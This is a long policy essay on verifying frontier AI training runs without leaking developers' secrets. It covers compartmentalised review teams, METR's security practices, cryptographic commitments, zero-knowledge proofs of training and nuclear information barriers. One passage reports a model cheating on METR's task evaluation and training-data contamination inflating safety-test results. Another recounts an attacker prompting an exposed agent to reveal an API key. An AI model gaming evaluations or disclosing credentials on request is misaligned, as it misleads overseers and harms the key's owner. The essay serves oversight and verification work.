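A reading room limits how much information people can carry out, so it protects large secrets much better than small ones.

Someone typing 40 words, or about 200 characters, a minute would need roughly 19,000 years to copy the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. An algorithmic secret can be far smaller. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. The same typist could copy five lines of 60 characters, or 300 bytes, in 90 seconds.

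Limits on notes fail for the same reason. A reviewer allowed to take out one 2,000-character page a day would have taken out 90,000 characters after nine five-day weeks. That is less than a twenty-millionth of the size of the weights, but 300 times the length of the five lines of code.

Inspectors could strike out anything in the notes that looked like a coded message, but a reviewer could hide a number in the wording of ordinary sentences. Seven choices between two synonyms give 2^7 = 128 combinations, enough to encode any whole percentage from 0 to 100. A paragraph about the developer's fire alarms could therefore encode its chip efficiency. In practice, reviewers wouldn't need to encode a figure like "40%" because they could easily remember it.

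A reviewer who understood a method could explain it in ordinary language without remembering the code word for word, and engineers in B could then write their own version. They would still have to make it work on their own chips, so the secret would lose some of its value. But they would already know that the method works at large scale, which the original developer may have needed months and a great deal of computing power to find out.

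Anthropic has already had to rely on outsiders' discretion in this way. In a review separate from the embedded team's work, it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR's researchers still know the information that was redacted from the published report.

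The table sorts the example dossier by what a reviewer could take away without any notes. The judgements are rough.

| Dossier item | What a reviewer could remember | How well a reading room protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and compute | Both figures | Hardly at all |
| Architecture | The unpublished change | Poorly; only the full code is safe |
| Data mixture | The main proportions | Poorly for the recipe, well for the data |
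| Training environments | The ideas behind some of the 4,000 tasks | Well |
| Capability forecast | The expected scores | Hardly at all |
| Safety test plan | What the developer does not test | Poorly |
| Security plan | The worst weak points | Poorly; only detailed drawings are safe |
| Access to checkpoints | Test results, but not the weights | Very well |

A secure reading room protects checkpoints better than anything else in the dossier, and they are its most valuable item. Reviewers could test them thoroughly without leaving the room. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe access that lets evaluators run any process on a model but not copy its weights. Reviewers could then examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, and might notice a hidden ability that ordinary questioning would not reveal. Tlaie and Farrell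 call on-site evaluation the preferred format but consider it unfeasible at present.

Delaying reviewers' access could protect some of the other items in the table. Reviewers could read the compute plans just before the run begins, when rivals can already see the data centre. The delay would do little to protect the architecture, which stays valuable for much longer.

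## How can the work be divided so that no reviewer or intruder gets everything?

Because reviewers cannot unlearn a secret such as the unpublished architectural change, a reviewing body can limit the damage by restricting how many people read it and what else those people know. The usual method is to divide secrets into compartments, each open only to named people who need it for a defined task. Each reviewer can then leak less, and an intruder who steals one reviewer's password gets only that reviewer's files. The drawback is that some dangers are visible only to someone with access to two compartments.

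### Four teams and a panel

Suppose twelve reviewers handle the example dossier in four teams of three. Each team reads its own items, answers one question and sends a grade to a panel. The grade is "acceptable", "unacceptable", or "acceptable on conditions", with the conditions taken from a standard list. The panel, which never sees the dossier, uses the grades to decide whether the run may start.

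| Team | What it reads | Question it answers | What a member could take home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip count, architecture | Does the compute figure understate what the model will be able to do? | Chip efficiency and the unpublished change |
| Data | Data mixture, training environments | Is the developer teaching the model anything hazardous? | The main proportions and ideas for practice tasks |
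| Safety tests | Capability forecast, test plan, checkpoints | Would the developer notice danger in time? | Expected scores, test results and gaps in the tests |
| Security | Security plan | Could a thief take the weights? | The worst weak points |

Three people now know the unpublished change instead of twelve, though it is as easy to remember as before. If each reviewer had a 2% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance that the change got out would fall from about 22% to 6%. The chance that somebody leaked something would still be 22%, but each leak would give away only part of the dossier. The compute team remains the most dangerous, so the body could split it again and have B's reviewers count chips while neutral reviewers read the architecture.

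The panel learns very little from the grades, since four teams with three possible grades each can produce only 81 combinations, far too few to describe a training method. But panel members may have other information. Suppose a member from B knows from satellite pictures and power records that the developer has 500,000 chips and will run them for 100 days. If the compute team reported that the run would use between 1.5 and 2 × 10^27 operations, this member could work out that the developer gets 35 to 47% of the chips' maximum output. If the reported range were 10^27 to 10^28, the member could tell only that the figure was above 23%. The number of follow-up questions should also be limited, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

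The compartments also have to last from one application to the next, because the same developer may be reviewed repeatedly. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. A reviewer who read a developer's architecture one year and its data mixture the next would soon know most of its training recipe. Assigning her only to architecture would prevent that but would show her every developer's designs. The body could restrict her to one subject and one or two developers, but it would then need more experts.

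### Codenames and mock questioning

METR already compartmentalises information because it evaluates unreleased models for competing companies. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Staff put the level at the start of chat-channel and document names so nobody has to remember it.

When a company gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation may query the model, and they work in a secret copy of METR's code. They refer to the developer as the playful-panda lab, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

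Most of these rules address carelessness. New employees practise answering awkward questions in live mock interviews. The policy warns them about meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms and about betting on public prediction markets. It also warns against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, because an employee who says no about four companies and declines to answer about a fifth reveals that METR has access to the fifth company's model.

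A reviewing body could copy nearly all of this. Codenames would hide developers' identities less well than they do at METR, because very few developers could apply to use half a million chips. Mock questioning would help honest reviewers deflect questions from curious former colleagues, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer who wants to leak secrets.

### Risks that fall between teams

All four teams could honestly give a dangerous run an acceptable grade. Suppose 600 of the 4,000 practice tasks teach the model to find weaknesses in software. The data team accepts them because the developer sells a product for defending networks. The safety team reads a forecast of modest hacking scores and agrees that the planned tests are adequate for a model at that level. Anyone who had seen both the tasks and the forecast would ask why the developer expected only modest scores after that much practice.

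Training data can also undermine a safety test. If the web text includes published safety tests and discussions of the right answers, the model may later pass those tests because it has seen them, a problem known as contamination. The data team, looking for pathogens, would find nothing wrong, and the safety team would see excellent results.

Developers know about this problem. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) includes a claim about contamination in its argument that its models are not pursuing harmful goals. The company later had one of its Claude models criticise its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude pointed out that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A panel that received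 only grades could not discover such a failure.

Grades also don't show how much a result depends on judgement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. Two competent teams could have given the same model different grades, and the panel would not have known why.

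### Putting the findings back together

One remedy is to clear one person, an integrator, to check all four compartments for contradictions. With the entire dossier, the integrator would be the obvious person for B's intelligence service to approach. The six METR employees inside Anthropic are probably the nearest existing equivalent, and even they may not see the model architecture.

The integrator could instead read the teams' written reasons but not the underlying documents. If a team noted that 15% of the practice tasks involve hacking, the integrator could spot the contradiction with the forecast. The note would also reveal one of the developer's priorities, but to one person instead of a whole panel.

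Two teams could also hold a joint session on one specific question, such as whether the training data contain any of the planned tests, without showing each other everything. The safety team could hand over its test questions, and the data team could search for them and report the number of matches. The safety team would learn almost nothing about the recipe, but the data team would learn what the developer tests and therefore what it does not test.

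Joint sessions work only if someone has thought of the question to ask. Four teams form six pairs, and the body could draw on past experience to write standard questions for each pair. But an unfamiliar kind of model might fail in a way that none of those questions covered.

Finally, a team that could not reach a grade could appeal for wider access, as METR and Redwood Research did when they pressed OpenAI about gaps in its transcripts. The developer should not decide these appeals alone. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that evaluators can need information to judge risk that companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

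A successful appeal cannot be undone. If the other three teams each won an appeal to read the architecture, all twelve reviewers would know the unpublished change. The body should therefore try one-way questions and the integrator first, and allow an appeal only when a team can name the grade that the missing item might change.

### Two attacks on METR

Outsiders attacked METR twice in the spring of 2026. Compartments contained the damage from the first attack, but the second came while sensitive material was in the wrong compartment by mistake.

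In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a key that let METR use publicly available models. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a fault in it silently switched off the login check. This left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted an agent to reveal the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR (2026) explains that its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages, and that the key had no spending limit.

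The researcher had no access to unreleased models or company secrets, so the attacker could not get any through that account. METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything beyond the one key, and an outside security firm, Calif, confirmed its findings.

In early May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's public systems. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but somebody had included some output from sensitive ones.

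An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had touched the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no evidence that they discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR had taken the entry point offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR puts descriptions of companies' architectures and training processes in its most sensitive category of information, and it believes nobody accessed anything in that category in either incident. METR is judging its own security, but its account includes several embarrassing details it could have left out.

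### The car outside the OPCW

The OPCW has faced a more capable attacker, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. On 10 April 2018, four GRU officers flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, they rented a car and photographed the area around the OPCW's headquarters. On 13 April they parked at the hotel next door, with the back of the car facing the building. Equipment in the boot, with its antenna hidden under a jacket, could break into the OPCW's wifi, identify users and intercept their login details.

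Dutch intelligence officers, who had been watching since 11 April with help from a partner service, stopped the operation that afternoon and escorted the men out of the country. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the OPCW's security was not breached, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, but Dutch officials told reporters it was not clear whether the operation was connected to that investigation (Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*).

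Russia tried to hack the OPCW despite being a member, so a reviewing body should expect attacks from its own members. Compartments would help, since a stolen login opens only what its owner may read. But a capable host country stopped the attack on the OPCW, so when a reviewing body chooses its headquarters, it should consider whether the host could do the same.

The GRU officers also had train tickets to Switzerland for the following Tuesday, and one of their laptops had been used to research a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. Sending evidence away from headquarters does not protect it if an attacker can reach it at a less secure site.

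### One store or several

A central archive of dossiers would be worth attacking even if it were as secure as any developer. Anthropic's chief executive has valued some algorithmic secrets at $100 million. Suppose an attack costs $50 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. A thief attacking a developer with one such secret could expect to gain $25 million, which is less than the attack costs. If an archive held a different secret from each of five developers, the expected gain would be $125 million. The body would have to cut the thief's chance of success below one in ten to make the attack unprofitable.

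The dossiers might also be worth more together than separately. A thief who saw that three developers had independently adopted the same method would know it worked and could skip the experiments each had paid for.

Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote each company a separate private report and let each decide what non-public information about it could appear in the public one. That keeps the companies' secrets from one another, but an intruder in METR's systems might still find the secrets of all four.

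When developers share an evaluator, its mistakes can also affect all of them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, found that incidents its customers had disclosed came from a fault in a single test scenario.

If each developer keeps its own dossier, a thief who wants five dossiers has to break into five companies. The developer already had the secrets, so the review creates no second copy to steal. METR and Redwood Research worked this way when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that their two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which "never left the premises". OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received a summary.

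Developers lose secrets too. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left details of an unreleased model in an unsecured data store. A central archive would not have prevented that, because Anthropic would still have had its own copy. The more serious objection to leaving files with developers is that they could alter a file between visits, so the body would need a way to detect changes without keeping the file.

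### Tracing a leak

To help trace leaks, the body could give each reviewer a slightly different copy of each document. Choosing between two synonyms at four places in the text produces sixteen versions, enough to identify which of the twelve reviewers a leaked copy came from. Two reviewers who compared their copies could find the differences and remove them, so a careful body would vary the text in many more than four places.

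The reading room's access logs could also show that a reviewer had opened files outside her compartment, or that only three people had read a leaked page.

Neither method catches a spoken summary. If a reviewer from the compute team explains the unpublished change to an engineer in B, she uses her own words, so the marked synonyms are lost. The log shows only that she and her two teammates read the architecture, as their jobs required.

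She is also not the only suspect. Suppose 200 of the developer's employees know about the change too. Even if each of the three reviewers were ten times as likely to leak as each employee, the chance that a leak came from a reviewer would be only about 13%.

The body could mark the facts instead of the wording, for example by giving each reviewer a different false value for one setting in the training method. A reviewer who leaked the method in conversation could still pass on the false value, which might then show up in B's own training runs. But to see it there, A would have to find out what B was doing inside its data centres, and the reviewers would be judging a run that the developer did not intend to carry out.

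Leak investigations can also frighten people into silence. Mikita Balesni, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried their personal phones would be searched for messages to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed his account. Reviewers who feared the same treatment might avoid the joint sessions where the teams could notice that their findings conflict.

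## Which claims can be proved mathematically without showing the evidence?

For some claims in the example dossier, the developer could hand over a mathematical proof instead of the evidence. Reviewers could not leak the secrets in that evidence because they would never see it. B's engineers could check the proof on their own computers, so B would not have to trust a neutral reviewer from C.

Cryptographers can already prove simple facts about hidden numbers and files. Proving that a developer trained a frontier model as it claimed would take centuries with today's methods. Some claims, such as the claim that a safety test plan is adequate, cannot be expressed mathematically.

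### Fixing the data in advance

Before proving anything about its training data, the developer has to fix what the data are. It can do this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, usually 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Handing over the fingerprint before training is called a commitment, because the developer cannot later swap the file for another without changing the fingerprint.

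A plain fingerprint does not hide a short message. If the developer committed to its chip count by hashing "500,000", B could hash every whole number up to a million within seconds and see which fingerprint matched. The developer therefore attaches a long random number to the count before hashing, and keeps that number secret until it wants to reveal the count.

With one fingerprint for all its data, the developer would have to show everything in order to prove anything. A Merkle tree avoids this. Suppose the data consist of eight files:

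1. The developer hashes each file, which gives eight fingerprints.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two, and then a single one, called the root.
3. It gives the root to the reviewing body before training begins.
4. Months later, the body asks to see file 3. The developer hands over that file and three fingerprints: the one for file 4, the one for files 1 and 2 together, and the one for files 5 to 8.
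5. The body hashes file 3, combines the result with the other three fingerprints in turn, and checks that it arrives at the root.

The other seven files stay secret. For a list of a billion files, the developer would need to hand over only 30 fingerprints, which total less than a kilobyte.

The developer can also show that a file is absent. It sorts the files by fingerprint before building the tree, and later opens the two neighbours between which the missing file would fall. It must also prove that the whole list is sorted, which requires a zero-knowledge proof if the list is to stay hidden.

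### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million.

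Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, require four properties of such a proof:

- Completeness: an honest person can prove a true statement. Anna sees the colours, so she gets every round right.
- Soundness: a cheat almost never gets a false statement accepted. Here the chance is (1/2)^20.
- Zero knowledge: the other side learns only that the statement is true. Ben already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so Anna's answers don't help him work out which one is red.
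- Succinctness: the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the calculation it covers. This matters for long calculations, not for Anna's game.

Like Anna, a developer can prove facts about a computation by answering random questions about it. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the "sumcheck" method tests such a sum. The developer commits to the numbers and states the total. The checker sends a random challenge, and the developer answers with a short formula that halves the number of terms left to check. After 30 rounds, a sum of a billion terms has shrunk to a single value, which the checker compares with the commitment. If the total was false, the comparison will almost certainly fail. For operations that are not sums,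 the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

The developer can also replace the checker's challenges with hashes of its own earlier messages, because it cannot predict or freely choose those hashes. Nobody then has to ask questions in person, and every member state can check the same proof.

### Proofs about training

The earliest of these methods hides little from the checker. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer records the weights at many points in training, the data used at each step, signatures of those data, and the settings. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a checker would repeat some of the steps and see whether the weights came out nearly the same. Repeating every step would mean training the whole model again. The checker needs the weights and the data, which commercial developers may not want to reveal.

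*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on proving which data produced a model. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines every chance event in training, so that it cannot search for a convenient one afterwards. A checker can also test whether a particular example was in the recent training data, because a model briefly fits recent examples too closely. These checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning. But somebody still has to run the saved checkpoints, so A would want this done on a machine that B's reviewers could not copy from.

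A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a committed model came from correct training on a committed dataset, without revealing either. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, built an early one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen that does this for an image-recognition network. Each new Kaizen proof covers the latest round of training and confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the size of the proof doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

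*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system called ZkAudit. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data or weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it calculated correctly. One trial checked whether any training image closely resembled a copyright holder's picture. The audit of a dataset with about a thousand training images cost $108. The developer would have to refuse calculations whose answers would reveal secrets, such as a list of all the training data.

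ZkAudit hides the weights and the data but reveals the architecture, which is a serious drawback for the example developer because it would expose the unpublished change. A more general proof could treat the architecture as hidden data too, but it would take more computation.

Since 2025, researchers have moved on to language models. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that steps of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, were done correctly without revealing the weights or the training text. The method covers only a kind of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones. Each step the researchers tested used a single piece of text.

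Liang and colleagues test the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot train the model to pass. The auditor needs fresh passages each time and, here too, must know the architecture.

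| System | Largest model tested | What one proof covers | Proving time | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The training | 10 minutes, after about an hour's preparation | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | One round on 16 images; later rounds can be added | 15 minutes per round | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
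| ZkAudit | 3.5 million weights | One step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision | 9 kB | 0.01 seconds |
| zkLoRA | 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on one text | Up to 249 seconds, plus up to 554 for commitments | Commitments of up to 233 MB | Up to 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | One test of a finished model on 512 tokens (word fragments) | 131 seconds | About 20 MB for models a tenth as large | Under 0.5 seconds |

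The last row is less reliable than it looks because Liang and colleagues timed the separate parts of the calculation on artificial inputs and added up the results, rather than timing a complete proof for a real model. Checking times also vary between tests. When Xia and colleagues, one of whom had helped develop zkLoRA, ran it, checking took 12 to 47 seconds.

### How far this is from a frontier run

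Proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model gave a certain answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes far longer and often involves randomness, and that each step depends on the last.

The zkLoRA measurements give a rough idea of how far such proofs are from covering a frontier run. Xia and colleagues proved one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model on a 2,048-token text in 253 seconds, using a single A100, an AI chip from 2020. At about four operations per weight per token, that step takes 5.7 × 10^13 operations. The run in the example dossier takes 1.7 × 10^27, or about 30 trillion times as many. If proving time grew in proportion, half a million A100s would need about 480 years to prove the run. Newer chips would be faster, but a frontier run also changes every weight, which is harder to prove than this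 kind of fine-tuning.

Xia and colleagues also estimate that proving the step takes about 1,000 times as long as carrying it out in the published zkLoRA results, and 5,000 to 11,100 times as long in their own tests. At those rates, proving a 100-day run on the developer's own chips would take between 274 and about 3,000 years. The 11,100-fold figure is doubtful because it implies that carrying out the step took 0.023 seconds, which seems too fast for a whole model of that size on an A100.

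Special hardware could help, but usually by less than its designers' best figures. One system that Xia and colleagues reviewed made sumcheck almost eight times faster, but the whole proof was at most 1.64 times faster because another part of the work then limited the speed. Under the 480-year estimate, proving would have to be about 17,500 times faster to finish within the example's 100 days on a tenth as many chips.

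The developer could avoid most of this work by proving only a sample. It would commit to its intermediate results as it trained, and later prove the steps that the body picked at random. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that already prove samples instead of the whole training process. Suppose a run has a million steps and the developer cheats in 1% of them. A sample of 300 steps would include at least one of the dishonest steps about 95% of the time. If the developer cheated in only ten steps, though, the sample would miss all of them 99.7% of the time. Proving 300 whole steps would also still occupy all half a million chips for about 53 days.

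The body could sample smaller pieces of each step, or have a sealed processor repeat them instead of demanding a proof. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that uses a sealed processor in this way. It slowed training by 11 to 36% and had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples on a 14-billion-weight model, so storage needs would grow quickly in a frontier run.

Testing a finished checkpoint is much closer to practical. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof would take 131 seconds per passage for a model with 13 billion weights. If that time grew in proportion to size, a trillion-weight model would need about 2.8 hours per passage on one chip, and a thousand chips could prove the results for a thousand passages in about the same time. Committing to the weights would take one chip another day and a half, but the developer would do that only once per checkpoint.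 These estimates assume that the larger model fits in the chips' memory and that the separately timed parts work together.

The passages in that calculation are short, and the model only predicts them. Proving long answers that a model writes itself, such as an attempt to hack a test network, would take more computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of a model's answers, and judged that the method still needs research. A company called Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of August, outsiders had no way to repeat the test.

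Given this overhead, proofs seem better suited to occasional, important questions. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly concludes that full zero-knowledge audits suit checks made on request, while sampling or sealed hardware suits constant monitoring.

### The dossier, item by item

Before approving a run, the body could ask for proofs only about things that already exist, such as the data and the plans. Proofs about the weights would have to wait for the first checkpoint. The table gives one provable claim for each item in the example dossier, though its judgements are rough.

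| Dossier item | A claim the developer could prove | Provable today? | A related claim with no mathematical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and compute | The declared figure is below the limit | Yes | The chips did no other work |
| Architecture | The hidden design has fewer than a set number of weights | In principle | The unpublished change will not make the model dangerous |
| Data mixture | The committed data include no exact copy of a listed file | Yes | Nothing in the data is hazardous |
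| Training environments | None of the 4,000 tasks is on a banned list | Yes | The tasks together teach no dangerous skill |
| Capability forecast | The developer fixed the forecast before the run | Yes | The forecast is sound |
| Safety test plan | The developer has not changed the tests or the results that would stop the run | Yes | The plan is adequate |
| Security plan | The plan is the one the body approved | Yes | A thief would fail |
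| Access to checkpoints | The hidden weights score below a limit on chosen tests | In principle at frontier scale | The model is safe |

For the claim in the first row, a proof that the hidden figure is below the limit means nobody needs to read the figure, so no reviewer can use it to work out the developer's chip efficiency. A secure reading room cannot prevent that inference, because reviewers there see the figure.

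Most of the other claims marked "yes" are modest. A commitment to the capability forecast prevents the developer from rewriting it after a surprising test result, but the original forecast may have been careless. Someone still has to read the security plan to judge whether it is good.

A computer can settle whether a file was in the committed data by comparing fingerprints, and everyone who accepts the method must accept the answer. But to judge whether a safety plan is adequate, somebody has to imagine how a new model might cause harm and decide whether the tests would reveal it in time. Two honest experts could disagree about that even after reading everything, so no amount of computing power would settle it.

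The body could make the vague claim exact by defining an adequate plan as, for example, one that includes twelve named tests and requires the run to stop if any score passes a limit. The developer could then prove that its plan qualifies without revealing the rest of it. But the proof would show only that the plan meets the definition, which may leave out the danger that matters. Baker and colleagues point out that verification in general has this limit, since states can confirm that a model obeys a technical rule even if the rule is the wrong one.

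A proof that a file is missing from the training data covers only that exact file. A copy with one changed comma has a different fingerprint, so the developer could truthfully prove the original absent while training on the copy. ZkAudit's copyright test reduces this problem by measuring resemblance, but people then have to agree on how much resemblance is too much. "Hazardous" is even harder to define. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a trusted AI system read sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which they think could be possible within one to four years. Both states would then have to trust the system's judgement instead of relying on a proof.

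### The gap between the proof and the world

A developer could give the body a valid proof about one training run and carry out another in secret. The proof covers only the data, weights and calculations the developer committed to, so it doesn't reveal a run the developer never declared.

False inputs cause a similar problem. A proof made before training can show that the committed files include nothing on a banned list, but not that the developer will train on those files. A full proof of training would connect the files to the finished weights, but the developer might then deploy a different model. The files themselves may also be misleading, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against deliberate tampering with the training data.

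The calculation being proved may also differ from the one used in training. AI training usually uses approximate decimal numbers, while these proofs use whole numbers, so Liang and colleagues prove facts about a copy of the model with rounded weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues trained image models from the start in a number format suited to such proofs and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Xia and colleagues say it is still unknown whether similar formats would preserve accuracy when training large language models.

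A true statement can mislead in other ways. Xia and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. A proof that the large model ran correctly would still be valid, but the body would learn little from it about what a model of that size could do. Software errors are another danger. In one public proof program that Xia and colleagues tested, somebody could alter the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code had not tied the proof to the weights' values. A and B would both need to inspect the checking software before relying on it.

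The usual reply is to combine proofs with physical monitoring. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from finding undeclared computing. Proofs help only with the first. To find undeclared computing, monitors could use power meters, devices that record traffic between chips, or features in the chips themselves to estimate how much work the chips did. They would then compare the estimate with the work required for the run the developer had proved. If the two matched, the data centre would have had little capacity left for a second large run.

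What counts as "little" depends on how accurate the instruments are. If the monitors could measure the example developer's computing to within 5%, the unexplained part could be as large as 8.5 × 10^25 operations, about four times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The instruments also would not cover undeclared data centres, so the body would still depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services to find them.

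Monitors would also need to connect the commitments to the actual chips. A device on the cables could fingerprint the data passing through them and compare the fingerprints with the developer's commitments. That would make it much harder for the developer to prove one calculation while running another. Xia and colleagues know of no published design for such a device. It would also have to handle the developer's most valuable secrets in a building where both A and B had reason to tamper with it.

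## Can a jointly trusted machine inspect what people may not see?

Since the 1990s, arms-control engineers have been trying to build a machine that two rival states could both trust to inspect a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. American and Russian treaties have so far limited deployed weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering warheads in storage, or requiring states to dismantle them, would need a way to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead. Inspectors could not look inside, because what they saw might help their own country build one.

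### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result. A detector records the radiation from the container, and a computer checks the readings, which nobody sees, against conditions that both sides have accepted. A green or red light then shows whether the readings meet those conditions.

The condition may be a threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that the host then knows exactly which ways of cheating would go unnoticed. The device can instead compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine. That would show whether the host had removed any material, but the device then has to process a detailed fingerprint of a secret weapon.

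The host fears that the device will leak the secret, the inspector fears that it will show a false result, and each side's remedy makes the other's problem worse. The host wants to examine the device before it goes near a warhead, perhaps without the inspector in the room. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) identifies this as a prime opportunity for tampering. The inspector might want to take the device home afterwards to look for signs of tampering, but would then also have any readings left in its memory. Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon and controls both the device and the room can rig the device to show green on demand.

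### The British and Norwegian device

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the engineers could not discuss anything that would help someone make one. Their device measures gamma rays to check only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material. It does not reveal the exact ratio.

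*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered instrument made from ordinary commercial parts. Engineers wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in code close to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to check. They tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. It worked in a laboratory, but the British and Norwegian governments still called it a research tool and expected difficulties in using it for a real inspection.

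An exercise in 2010 had already revealed one of those difficulties. Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site and had to plan how to use a radiation detector there. Their hosts would not give them building plans or discuss how the warhead containers were made, so the inspectors could not tell whether the detector would work on the containers or whether the hosts could fake a reading. Even a perfect device would not have solved this, because the inspectors knew too little about the room where they would use it.

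The two governments recommended that both sides design such equipment together from the start, agreeing on what data it collects, how it analyses that data, and every part of the hardware and software. Both must also guard it after they have checked it, which takes a lot of time.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted information barrier. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. It has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers could hardly have hidden a switch in it to cheat at warhead inspections decades later. This remedy is not available for frontier AI, where a single chip has tens of billions of transistors.

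### Never measuring the secret

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that an information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier itself. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method borrows the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography to compare two warheads without any person or computer recording what either looks like.

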